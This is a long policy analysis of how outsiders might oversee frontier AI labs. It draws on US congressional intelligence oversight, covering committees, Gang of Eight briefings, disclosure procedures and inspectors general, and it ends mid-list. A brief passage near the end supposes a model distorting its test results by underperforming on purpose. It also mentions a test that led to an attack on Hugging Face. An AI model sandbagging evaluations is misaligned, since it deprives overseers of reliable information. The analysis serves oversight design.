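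On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment. Each would also have an external auditor and an internal team to check that the controls work. The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

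Monitoring during training is better than a review at the end. But the company hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Whether the accord helps outsiders depends on whom the auditor may tell. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their commitments.

An auditor may also look for the wrong things. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warning that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks. An evaluator testing whether a model helps build biological weapons could easily miss an executive using it to research a political opponent. Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, adds that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other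 tools to back them up.

State laws are harder for a company to walk away from. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. That is a long wait when a lab can finish and replace several models in a year. An annual audit may also come too late to stop misuse, though the prospect of an audit could deter it.

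### Bills in Congress

Several bills would write outside oversight of AI developers into law instead of relying on promises. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill. The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives that bill's definitions.

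| Bill | What outsiders would get | Weakness for unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent audits, transparency reports and incident reports | Audits of AI systems that help build new models appear only in a planned revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Incident reports to Homeland Security within 15 days; power to order a shutdown | Covers only systems offered to others, and leaves out incidents during structured testing |
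| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA access to the model and to information about its training, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | Review comes before release, and goes to one agency under the president |

The Kill Switch Act shows how easily a law can miss unreleased models. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill also applies only if an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and an unreleased model has earned nothing.

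The American AI Security Act would give the NSA something close to a veto, because release would generally depend on following its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, which would protect companies against endless delay. But a faction inside the government could still approve a model for its own reasons, or hold up a release for two months because it disliked the company. The bill would be safer if a second body, outside the president's control, saw the same evidence.

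Trahan's proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act come closest to addressing internal use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original bill would stop states from adding new duties in several areas. By late November she had published an outline but no bill text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse.

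### The new Congress

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs, who largely control subpoenas, and so will be able to compel executives and officials to testify. The Democratic senators who wrote letters in 2026 were in the minority and could do little when the administration withheld information. Democrats and outside groups have already listed AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject to investigate.

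The change also means one party will no longer control the White House and both chambers of Congress. Divided government makes it less likely that a single faction could silence every overseer, at least until the next election. It may also make the hearings more partisan and give companies an incentive to please whichever side seems more useful to them.

Congress has not decided which members should oversee the labs. AI affects defence, energy, jobs and consumer protection, so many committees can claim jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

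More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. After an AI incident, the caucus plans to work out quickly what went wrong and advise Congress. A caucus is an informal group and cannot demand documents, so its members will rely on their contacts in the companies, the government and the intelligence agencies.

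## How do the congressional intelligence committees learn secrets, and what can they do with them?

The House and Senate intelligence committees are American government's closest equivalent to the cross-party group of legislators that Forethought wants to see inside AI labs. Intelligence agencies must by law inform these two committees, while AI companies mostly brief Congress voluntarily. The committees can question officials, write laws and influence budgets, but they find it very hard to publish a secret that the president wants to keep.

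### What the agencies must tell them

Under the U.S. Code, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The agencies do not need the committees' approval to go ahead with them. The president must also promptly report any illegal activity and what the government is doing to correct it.

The U.S. Code also gives the heads of the agencies a matching duty. They must report significant failures in writing and explain why the failures matter. If either committee asks for material it needs for its work, the agency heads must hand it over, including the legal basis for an activity.

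The rules for covert action are stricter. Even in an emergency, the president must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that takes a significant part and disclose whether the government plans to use outsiders. It cannot authorise anything illegal or anything that has already happened. Ronald Reagan had signed a retroactive finding in December 1985 to cover a missile shipment to Iran the month before, and his national security adviser later destroyed the document.

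A committee cannot ask about a programme it has never heard of. Since 2022, agency heads have had to notify the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers before creating a controlled access programme, which only a short list of people may know about. The director of national intelligence must also brief them on each programme at least twice a year.

The main weakness is a clause that requires agency heads to inform the committees with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. An administration can cite this clause to withhold information. The committees can respond with another clause, under which the risk of unauthorised disclosure does not justify withholding information from them. The law sets no fine or prison sentence for an official who simply fails to inform the committees. For the most sensitive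 covert actions, the president may tell only eight members of Congress.

### Who reads the files

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their election entitles them to see secrets, but House committee members must swear an oath not to disclose what they learn. Staff need a clearance and a reason to see each document, and the papers normally stay in a secure facility in the committee's offices. A senator who sits on three other committees will therefore depend a lot on the staff.

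The *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure*, printed in the Congressional Record in 2025, make it difficult for one party to control those staff. The chair and the vice chair, who is from the minority party, appoint them jointly unless the full committee votes on an appointment. The minority's staff director can read all the committee's files. The committee employs its own auditors, and its staff director must ensure that members consider covert action programmes at least once a quarter.

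Most of this work happens in private. The House committee never opens its briefings to the public, and it can close a hearing with only two members present, as long as one belongs to the minority and votes on the motion. Closed sessions let officials speak freely, but outside experts aren't there to hear misleading answers and object to them.

### Secret budgets

Each year the committees write an intelligence authorisation bill, which limits spending and can create, restrict or end programmes. The amounts go in a classified schedule that has the legal status of public law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51*. This lets Congress put binding limits on a secret activity without revealing that it exists. Any senator may read the schedule under the committee's rules.

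The committees' power to authorise spending is weaker than it looks, because separate appropriations committees provide the money. No intelligence authorisation bill became law for fiscal years 2006 to 2009, and the agencies kept operating. George W. Bush vetoed one of the bills in 2008 because it would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual.

The September 11 commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It proposed either a single joint committee of both chambers or stronger, standing committees in place of the existing ones (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Congress adopted neither proposal in full.

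### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

The Senate gave itself a way to overrule the president on secrecy when it created its committee in 1976. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on a blog about congressional law, sets out the steps:

1. The committee votes that publishing the information would serve the public interest.
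2. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. Without a valid objection, the committee may publish.
4. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders acting jointly may refer the question to the full Senate. Nobody has to refer it.
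5. The Senate debates in closed session, starting on the fourth day after the referral, and must finish by the end of the ninth. It then votes in public, without revealing the information. It can publish some or all of the material, keep it secret, or send it back to the committee to decide.

As of August 2014, the full Senate had apparently never held such a vote. The procedure may still give the committee some bargaining power, since a president might prefer a negotiated release to a public fight. But a faction with a committee majority can stop the process at the first step.

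An individual senator has fewer options. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was false, but the public found out only in June, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked. The Constitution would have protected Wyden from prosecution for revealing the programme in a Senate speech, but the Senate could still have punished him, and he would probably have lost his access to secrets.

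### Who picks the members

Both committees have the same legal right to information, but they distribute power very differently.

| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Party balance, 2025–26 | 9 Republicans, 8 Democrats | 14 Republicans, 10 Democrats |
| Who chooses members | Each party's leader | The Speaker, who by custom accepts the minority leader's choices |
| Senior minority member | A vice chair, who presides when the chair is away | A ranking member, whom the chair consults |
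| Starting an investigation | Five members ask the chair or vice chair to authorise it | The chair must approve |
| Issuing a subpoena | The committee authorises it | The chair can authorise it alone, or the committee can vote |

According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, the majority party has only one more seat than the minority on the Senate committee, however large its majority in the chamber. A single senator who crosses party lines can therefore decide whether the committee issues a subpoena or starts the disclosure procedure. The minority can apparently start an investigation by itself, since five of its members can ask the vice chair to authorise one, but it would need support from the other party to compel testimony.

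In the House, much more depends on the chair. The House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* let the chair halt or end an investigation at the chair's discretion, after telling the ranking member. Because the committee is a select committee, under House rules the Speaker appoints its members, including the chair, and may remove them at any time. For standing committees, the parties nominate members and the whole House elects them. The Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025) notes that the intelligence committee may have up to 25 members, with no more than 14 from one party. This limit guarantees the minority some seats but does not give it the right to decide who fills them.

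### The study of CIA interrogation

After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used methods such as waterboarding on some of them. It first briefed the full Senate committee in September 2006, four years after the programme began and hours before President Bush announced it publicly. In late 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee looked into the tapes and in March 2009 voted 14 to 1 for a full study of the programme.

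The committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records but did not interview CIA officers, because the Justice Department had an open criminal investigation. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the study for the same reason. In December 2012 the committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favour. It concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had given inaccurate accounts of the programme to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied that it had systematically misled anyone.

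The staff had to read the documents in a building the CIA leased, on a network the CIA had set up. Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the committee, said that in 2010 the agency twice removed documents it had already provided, about 920 documents or pages in total. The staff also found an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, supported some of their conclusions. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had got the review, and a CIA lawyer asked the Justice Department to consider charges against the staff. John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first dismissed the accusation that the agency had spied on the Senate. He apologised in July, after the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone from the CIA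 or the committee.

An auditor who reads an AI lab's records on the lab's own servers would run the same risk. The lab could delete files, or watch which ones the auditor opens and use that to prepare its defence.

The committee voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to ask for declassification of the report's summary and conclusions. Some Republicans who disagreed with the report voted to release it anyway. Feinstein could have asked for a vote under the Senate's disclosure procedure, which would have given the president a deadline. Point of Order's *SSCI’s Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate’s Prerogatives* (2014) criticises her for leaving the decision to the executive branch instead. The CIA, the subject of the report, led the declassification review, and the argument over redactions lasted eight months.

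The committee published about 500 pages of its report on 9 December 2014, shortly before Republicans took over the Senate. The incoming chair, Richard Burr, soon asked the administration to return its copies of the full report, which remains secret. If the committee had waited a few more weeks, it might not have published anything.

The study is probably the best evidence that a committee with access to raw records can discover what briefers had concealed. But the study took almost six years and began after Barack Obama had ended the programme.

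### Two inquiries into Russian interference

In 2017 both committees started investigating Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election and its contacts with Donald Trump's campaign. Both had Republican chairs and worked largely in secret, but only the Senate inquiry stayed bipartisan.

The House committee's chair, Devin Nunes, had served on Trump's transition team. He stepped back from leading the committee's Russia inquiry in April 2017, during an ethics investigation into whether he had disclosed classified information, but remained chair. The committee's Republicans ended the inquiry in March 2018 over Democratic objections. They reported finding no evidence of collusion between Trump's campaign and Russia, while the Democrats said the committee had failed to pursue important witnesses and records.

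The two parties also fought over memos about how the FBI obtained permission to wiretap a former Trump adviser. In January 2018 the committee used the House's disclosure rule to release a Republican memo that accused the FBI of abuse. The rule gives the president five days to object, and Trump declassified the memo within four. On 5 February the committee voted to release the Democrats' rebuttal. According to Point of Order's *The HPSCI Russia Report, Reconsidered*, Trump neither declassified that memo nor objected in the form the rule requires, and the White House counsel sent a letter instead. The public got a redacted version on 24 February. A disclosure rule that looks neutral can help the president's side much more than the other.

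In the Senate, Burr led the inquiry with Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair. The committee interviewed more than 200 witnesses and subpoenaed the president's eldest son. It published five volumes in 2019 and 2020, and approved the last, which ran to nearly 1,000 pages, by 14 votes to 1. In that volume, the committee found that Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, had shared internal campaign information with a man it identified as a Russian intelligence officer. The parties attached opposing statements about whether this amounted to collusion, but they agreed on a long factual record. The inquiry took three and a half years and ended less than three months before the next presidential election.

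In January 2023 the Republican Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, refused to reappoint two Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, to the House intelligence committee. He accused Schiff, who had led the Democrats in the committee's Russia inquiry, of misleading the public. He also cited Swalwell's past contact with a suspected Chinese agent, though the FBI had not accused Swalwell of wrongdoing. McCarthy could exclude both men by himself, but he had to win a vote of the whole House to remove another Democrat, Ilhan Omar, from the Foreign Affairs Committee.

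In January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, Speaker Mike Johnson removed Michael Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House Intelligence Committee and replaced him with Rick Crawford. Turner said Johnson had mentioned "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's home in Florida. Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision and said the committee needed a fresh start. Whoever is right, future chairs now know they can lose the job suddenly, which gives them a reason to avoid investigations that would annoy the Speaker or the president.

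### The boat strikes of 2025

In September 2025 the United States began killing people on boats that, according to the Trump administration, carried drugs. By 24 October, ten strikes had killed at least 43 people. That day Senator Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the House committee's ranking Democrat, wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. In the letter, summarised in *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), they accused the administration of clearly violating its duty to keep the committees informed. They asked for the factual basis for the strikes, and whether intelligence agency lawyers had independently checked that agency staff could legally help.

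Five days later the administration explained its legal reasoning in a classified briefing to a dozen senators, all Republicans. The White House replied that the Pentagon had already held nine bipartisan briefings on the strikes, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing*. The next day, Pentagon officials came to a bipartisan House briefing without the lawyers members had expected to question. *Democrats Condemn Trump Administration for Secrecy on Boat Strikes* (Barnes, Jimison and Mineiro, 2025) reports that the officials said they could not answer legal questions because the lawyers were absent.

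The legal position is less clear than Warner and Himes suggested. The duty to inform covers intelligence activities, and the administration could argue that these were ordinary military operations. That argument is weaker for the intelligence used to choose the targets. The agencies must also disclose the legal basis for an intelligence activity when "either of the congressional intelligence committees" requests it. Warner and Himes each led the minority on his committee, so their letter probably did not count as a committee's request. To issue a subpoena, the Senate Democrats would have needed at least one Republican vote.

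Not all the Republicans were happy with the arrangement. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate committee, said he learned only on arrival that the briefing excluded Democrats, and he told the White House that the committee wanted to keep working on a bipartisan basis. Warner thought the Republicans should have walked out. In November the administration let members of both parties read the Justice Department's legal opinion. Bipartisan pressure may have helped, but members had no quick way to enforce their rights when the administration briefed only one party.

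### Few votes and little expertise

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that the committees would be weak even if agencies were more forthcoming. Voters rarely reward a member for intelligence work, because they cannot see it and it brings no money to their district. Few interest groups follow it closely enough to help or donate. A member who wants to be re-elected is better off working on farming, banking or local roads. According to the Congressional Research Service, Lee Hamilton, a former congressman and vice chair of the September 11 commission, similarly complained that most members put constituents and legislation ahead of oversight in general.

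Zegart also argues that members lack the expertise to ask good questions. Few arrive with a background in intelligence, and they cannot learn much about it from newspapers or lobbyists. Term limits make this worse. House members other than the chair and ranking member may generally serve on the committee for only four of any six two-year Congresses. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004. Zegart thinks Congress keeps the committees weak partly because members of other committees do not want to give up their power over the budget.

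Defenders of the committees reply that the lack of publicity helps. Without cameras, members have less to gain from attacking each other and can change their minds without embarrassment. The Senate's Russia inquiry and Rounds's reaction to the partisan briefing are good evidence for this. But the House committee also met in secret and still split. The Senate committee's narrow majority and shared control of staff probably helped, although two inquiries with different leaders cannot show how much.

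Even a well-run closed session may not produce agreement. On 4 December 2025 a senior admiral showed leading members of both committees a video of a boat strike in which a second attack had killed the survivors of the first. Afterwards Tom Cotton, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, defended the attack as lawful. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the footage one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. The Pentagon refused to publish the full video, so voters could not judge for themselves.

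## What happens when only eight members of Congress are told?

For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can brief the Gang of Eight instead of the full intelligence committees. Each chamber supplies two members from each party, so the group is always evenly split between Republicans and Democrats, which is rare among overseers. But its members have struggled to understand what officials told them, to object to it, and even to prove afterwards what they had heard.

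### The 1980 rule

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* contains the current version of the rule, which Congress first passed in 1980. The president may limit notice to the eight members if he or she decides that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". Nobody reviews that decision. The president must still report the finding before the operation begins, give each committee's chair a signed copy, and notify the eight in writing of any significant change to the operation.

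After the Iran-Contra affair, House and Senate negotiators wrote in a report accompanying the 1991 law that presidents should use limited notice only when an operation was so sensitive, or put lives at such risk, that as few people as possible should know. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also expected the president to tell equally few people within the executive branch. The law itself does not include this guidance.

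A president can also give no advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that a president who doesn't tell the eight members beforehand cannot tell only those eight afterwards. Congress thought "timely" meant within a few days. George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that standard but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer, and the negotiators conceded that they could not rule out such a claim by statute.

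The eight members have no veto and do not vote as a group. They can object to the president in private, and they have some indirect influence over funding. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The eight could persuade the committees not to refill it, but they would first have to tell the committees about the operation.

The senators who sponsored the 1980 rule wanted the eight members to decide when to inform the intelligence committees. They expected the committees to write procedures for this, but the committees' rules do not appear to contain any. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service still listed it as an open question whether the eight had ever done so.

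Secrecy also makes it hard for the eight to get advice. In a letter to President George W. Bush, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that members of the group could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues (Harman 2006). The statute contains none of these restrictions. Members who took part said, either publicly or to Congressional Research Service researchers, that the executive branch had insisted on the procedures.

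### What Congress added in 2010

In 2009 the House committee proposed a bill that would have required the president to brief every member of both intelligence committees unless a committee itself agreed to limit access. A member who objected to an operation could have filed the objection with the director of national intelligence, who would have had 48 hours to pass it to the president. Barack Obama's White House threatened a veto, saying that the bill would break with a long tradition. Secrecy News pointed out that the tradition went back only to 1980.

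The House eventually accepted the Senate's milder changes, which became law in 2010.

| What the president must now do | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Give written reasons for limiting notice | The president alone judges whether the reasons are good enough |
| Within 180 days, open the finding to all members of both committees or give written reasons for continued secrecy | The president can renew the secrecy without limit, and the new reasons go only to the eight |
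| Tell the other committee members that a limited notice exists, with a general description | The description can be as vague as the reasons for secrecy require |
| Keep a record of which members received the finding, and when | The record need not cover what officials said or whether anyone objected |

A president could limit knowledge of an operation to the eight members for a whole four-year term by renewing the secrecy about eight times. The notice to other members may therefore be the most useful change, because once they know a hidden operation exists, they can press the eight and the White House for more information.

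### Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people inside the United States without a court order. In October officials briefed the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The executive branch often briefs only these four members, known as the "Gang of Four", though neither the statute nor the committees' rules provide for this. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, had explained Bush's order to 80 or 90 of his own staff in a conference room. The staff needed to know about the programme to run it, but the size of the group suggests that a few more members of Congress could also have been told.

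Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate committee in January 2003. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard about the programme on 17 July, and he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. In the letter, quoted in CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*, he said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. In a longer extract published by Media Matters (2006), he adds that security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. The journalist James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

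Rockefeller kept a copy of his July 2003 letter and released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* revealed the programme. Pat Roberts, the Republican chair of the committee, told The Washington Times (2005) that he remembered no objection from Rockefeller at their many joint briefings. He said Rockefeller had often expressed support to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. The letter is much better evidence of Rockefeller's view when he wrote it than either man's memory. But it doesn't show what he said in later briefings, and he could have become more comfortable with the programme.

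Other Democrats said they had heard too little. Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee, remembered a "fairly mechanical" briefing about changes in international surveillance that didn't mention spying on people inside the country. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, who led the Senate Democrats in turn, said officials had left out important details. Nancy Pelosi's spokeswoman said Pelosi had raised concerns, including in a classified letter. These politicians had reason to distance themselves from the programme once it became controversial, but their accounts fit the letter Rockefeller wrote long before then.

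The sharpest dispute concerns a meeting on 10 March 2004. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of the programme had no legal support, and the acting attorney general refused to approve them. Cheney called the Gang of Eight to the White House to discuss the impasse, but nobody invited the Justice Department, so the eight heard only one side of the legal argument. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle all denied there was a consensus.

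Harman mainly complained that Bush had used the wrong procedure. The Gang of Eight rule applies to covert action, which the statute defines to exclude activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. She argued that both full committees should have been told about the surveillance. beSpacific's *Limited Congressional Briefings on NSA Spying* reports that a January 2006 memorandum from the Congressional Research Service also found the limited briefings inconsistent with the law. Three years later, Obama's nominees for director of national intelligence and CIA director, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, agreed that the surveillance was not covert action. The White House had continued the limited briefings even after the programme became public. According to Harman, Hayden was ready to brief the whole House committee in December 2005, but Bush's chief of staff refused.

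Harman herself had attended briefings since 2003. When Brit Hume of Fox News asked why she had not objected at the time, she called it a fair question. Part of the answer may be in her letter to Bush, where she wrote that she had reviewed the law and "now" believed the limited briefings violated it. She reached that view after the programme had become public, when she could discuss it with other people.

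### What did the CIA tell members about interrogation?

The Senate's study of CIA interrogation found that the agency first briefed the Senate committee's leaders on its harsh methods in September 2002, after using them. Graham, then the chair, asked for more information. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) reports that CIA officials, knowing he would soon leave his post, delayed further briefings until he had gone. According to the findings reproduced in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody before the agency briefed the full committee in 2006.

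In 2009 the argument turned to what the leaders had known. Pelosi, by then Speaker, had attended a briefing in September 2002 as the senior Democrat on the House committee. She said CIA officers had not told her that they were waterboarding anyone, and she accused the agency of misleading Congress. A briefing list that the CIA released in May 2009 indicated that officers had described the methods already in use. Porter Goss, the Republican who chaired the House committee in 2002 and later ran the CIA, also contradicted her. Panetta, then the CIA's director, defended his officers' honesty but said Congress would have to draw its own conclusions.

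The CIA's list was not entirely reliable either. It gave four dates for briefings of Graham, who was known for recording his daily activities in notebooks. After checking them, he told the agency that three of the briefings had never taken place, and the agency accepted this. The record of names and dates that Congress required in 2010 might have prevented that dispute, but it would have done little to settle the one with Pelosi, which was about what the officers said at the briefing.

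Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had led the House committee, was impatient with members who said they had been powerless. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. Harman had less success. In February 2003 she wrote to the CIA's general counsel, asking whether the president had approved the interrogation methods and urging the agency not to destroy its videotapes, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

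Officials may not have agreed on which rules applied. Hayden, who ran the CIA from 2006 to 2009, said the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action", whereas Blair said it was not one. The Senate study calls it a covert action programme and traces the CIA's power to detain people to a memorandum Bush signed in September 2001. If the study is right, Bush could have limited notice to the Gang of Eight, but the sponsors of the 1980 rule did not intend it to keep the committees uninformed for four years.

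### Three open military operations

On three recent occasions, the Trump administration decided whom in Congress to tell about a major military operation:

- **June 2025:** The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Republican leaders heard in advance, while the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees learned of the strikes afterwards.
- **January 2026:** American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The administration gave the Gang of Eight no prior notice and argued that telling Congress could have endangered the mission.
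- **February 2026:** The United States attacked Iran again. The White House said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had tried to call all eight beforehand and had reached seven.

These were open military operations, which the president announced within hours. The covert action statute may not apply to them, because the government did not mean to hide its role and the statute excludes "traditional" military activities. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and to report within 48 hours of doing so, but it does not mention the Gang of Eight. Calling the eight before an attack is a custom, and the three cases show that a president can easily follow it, ignore it or follow it for only one party. The administration also briefed only Republican senators on the legal basis for its boat strikes.

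The line between covert and military action has also moved. The Congressional Research Service counts Jimmy Carter's failed hostage rescue as a covert action. Since 1991, the statute has excluded traditional military activities from its definition of covert action, so a president today might well call a similar raid a military operation and bypass the statute.

Even the fullest of the three notices, in February 2026, gave the eight members little power. A member who gets a call shortly before an attack can ask the president to cancel it, but has no time to consult anyone or organise opposition.

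### Witnesses or accomplices?

Supporters of limited notice say that it informs the opposition's leaders while keeping a dangerous operation secret. The president then cannot claim that nobody outside the administration needed to know, and may drop a plan that would look terrible if one of those leaders later described it. The members can object, and they may one day have the power to investigate. Rockefeller became chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2007. In his additional views on the committee's study, he says he sent two staff members to read CIA cables about early interrogations, and that this work grew into the full study. In 2009 he and the Republican senator Olympia Snowe wrote that limited notice could still be useful for quick warnings about extraordinarily sensitive operations.

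Critics think the arrangement helps the president more than the opposition. The members cannot properly assess a programme or speak about it, but the administration can later point out that they knew. Bush and his advisers did this in 2005 by suggesting that congressional briefings had fully vetted the surveillance. Hayden went further after senators had criticised the CIA's programme in writing. He told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that it was "America's program". A leader who attended the briefings also has a personal reason to keep them secret, since disclosure will raise the question that Hume put to Harman.

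The critics seem closer to the truth while a programme remains secret. Rockefeller's letter went unused for 29 months and mattered only because someone else leaked the story to a newspaper. After a leak or a change of power, a member with a dated document can be a valuable witness. Without one, the member may end up arguing with an intelligence agency about a conversation from years before, as Pelosi did seven years after hers.

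### A briefing about an unreleased model

Suppose the White House tells the eight members that a lab has an unreleased model able to break into most computer networks, and that a few officials have started using it. If the briefing is meant to make the members witnesses, they need a written account they can use later of what the model can do, who is using it, and why. They also need a way to file a dated objection somewhere the president does not control, such as the intelligence committees' own secure offices.

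If the greater danger is that the eight become accomplices, a bare briefing could be worse than none. The president could say that both parties' leaders knew about the model, although none of them could tell whether the description was accurate. Rockefeller's difficulty would be greater here, because a member would have to judge test results that the model may have distorted by underperforming on purpose. The eight would need technical advisers chosen by neither the lab nor the White House. One shared adviser for each party would add only two people and, at the earlier example's 2% chance of a leak per person, would raise the group's overall risk of a leak from 15% to 18%.

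The full committees would also need to hear much sooner than 180 days later, because a lab may announce a model only weeks after its staff start using it. Under the current timetable, most committee members might not get a model's details until about the time the public could use it, or after the lab had replaced it.

The current statute would not require this briefing unless the government was using the model for a covert action abroad. It forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, so a president's circle that used a model against domestic opponents would have no lawful finding to report. A lab's executives could do the same without having to notify the eight members.

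## Can an inspector general stay independent of the people it inspects?

The eight members of Congress at a secret briefing depend on what officials tell them. An inspector general works inside the agency and can read its files and question its staff, so the inspector is harder to mislead. But the president can dismiss an inspector, and Donald Trump has dismissed many.

The inspector general of the intelligence community has the broadest remit. Congress created the office in 2010 to cover programmes under the director of national intelligence, who coordinates 18 agencies. The CIA and the NSA have their own inspectors general under similar laws.

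### An office inside the agency

The statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives the inspector direct access to all records on the programmes the office covers and lets the inspector question any employee or contractor of an intelligence agency. Officials cannot refuse access simply because a document is highly classified, and staff who do not cooperate can lose their jobs. The inspector chooses the office's staff and can subpoena private companies, though not government agencies. The director must also tell Congress how much money the inspector asked for, which makes it harder to underfund the office without Congress noticing.

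The inspector still works under the director's "general supervision". The director may stop any investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The inspector can then send the committees comments on those reasons.

Most of the inspector's reports reach Congress through the director, who can add comments but must forward the regular twice-yearly reports within 30 days and reports of flagrant abuses within seven days. The inspector reports straight to the committees in a few situations where a director would have the strongest reason to interfere, such as when an investigation focuses on a senior official or when the inspector cannot get important documents.

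Only the president can remove the inspector, and must send the committees detailed reasons 30 days beforehand. This is a form of removal protection, a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes or after a stated procedure. It is weak protection because the president can remove the inspector even if nobody accepts the reasons.

### How a whistleblower's complaint reaches Congress

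Intelligence staff can use a special procedure to tell Congress about an "urgent concern". This means a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress about one, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. Disagreements about policy do not count. The procedure has four steps:

1. The employee reports the concern to the inspector general and confirms that they intend to take it to Congress.
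2. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the inspector decides whether the complaint appears credible, then sends the decision and the complaint to the director.
3. The director has seven days to forward both to the intelligence committees.
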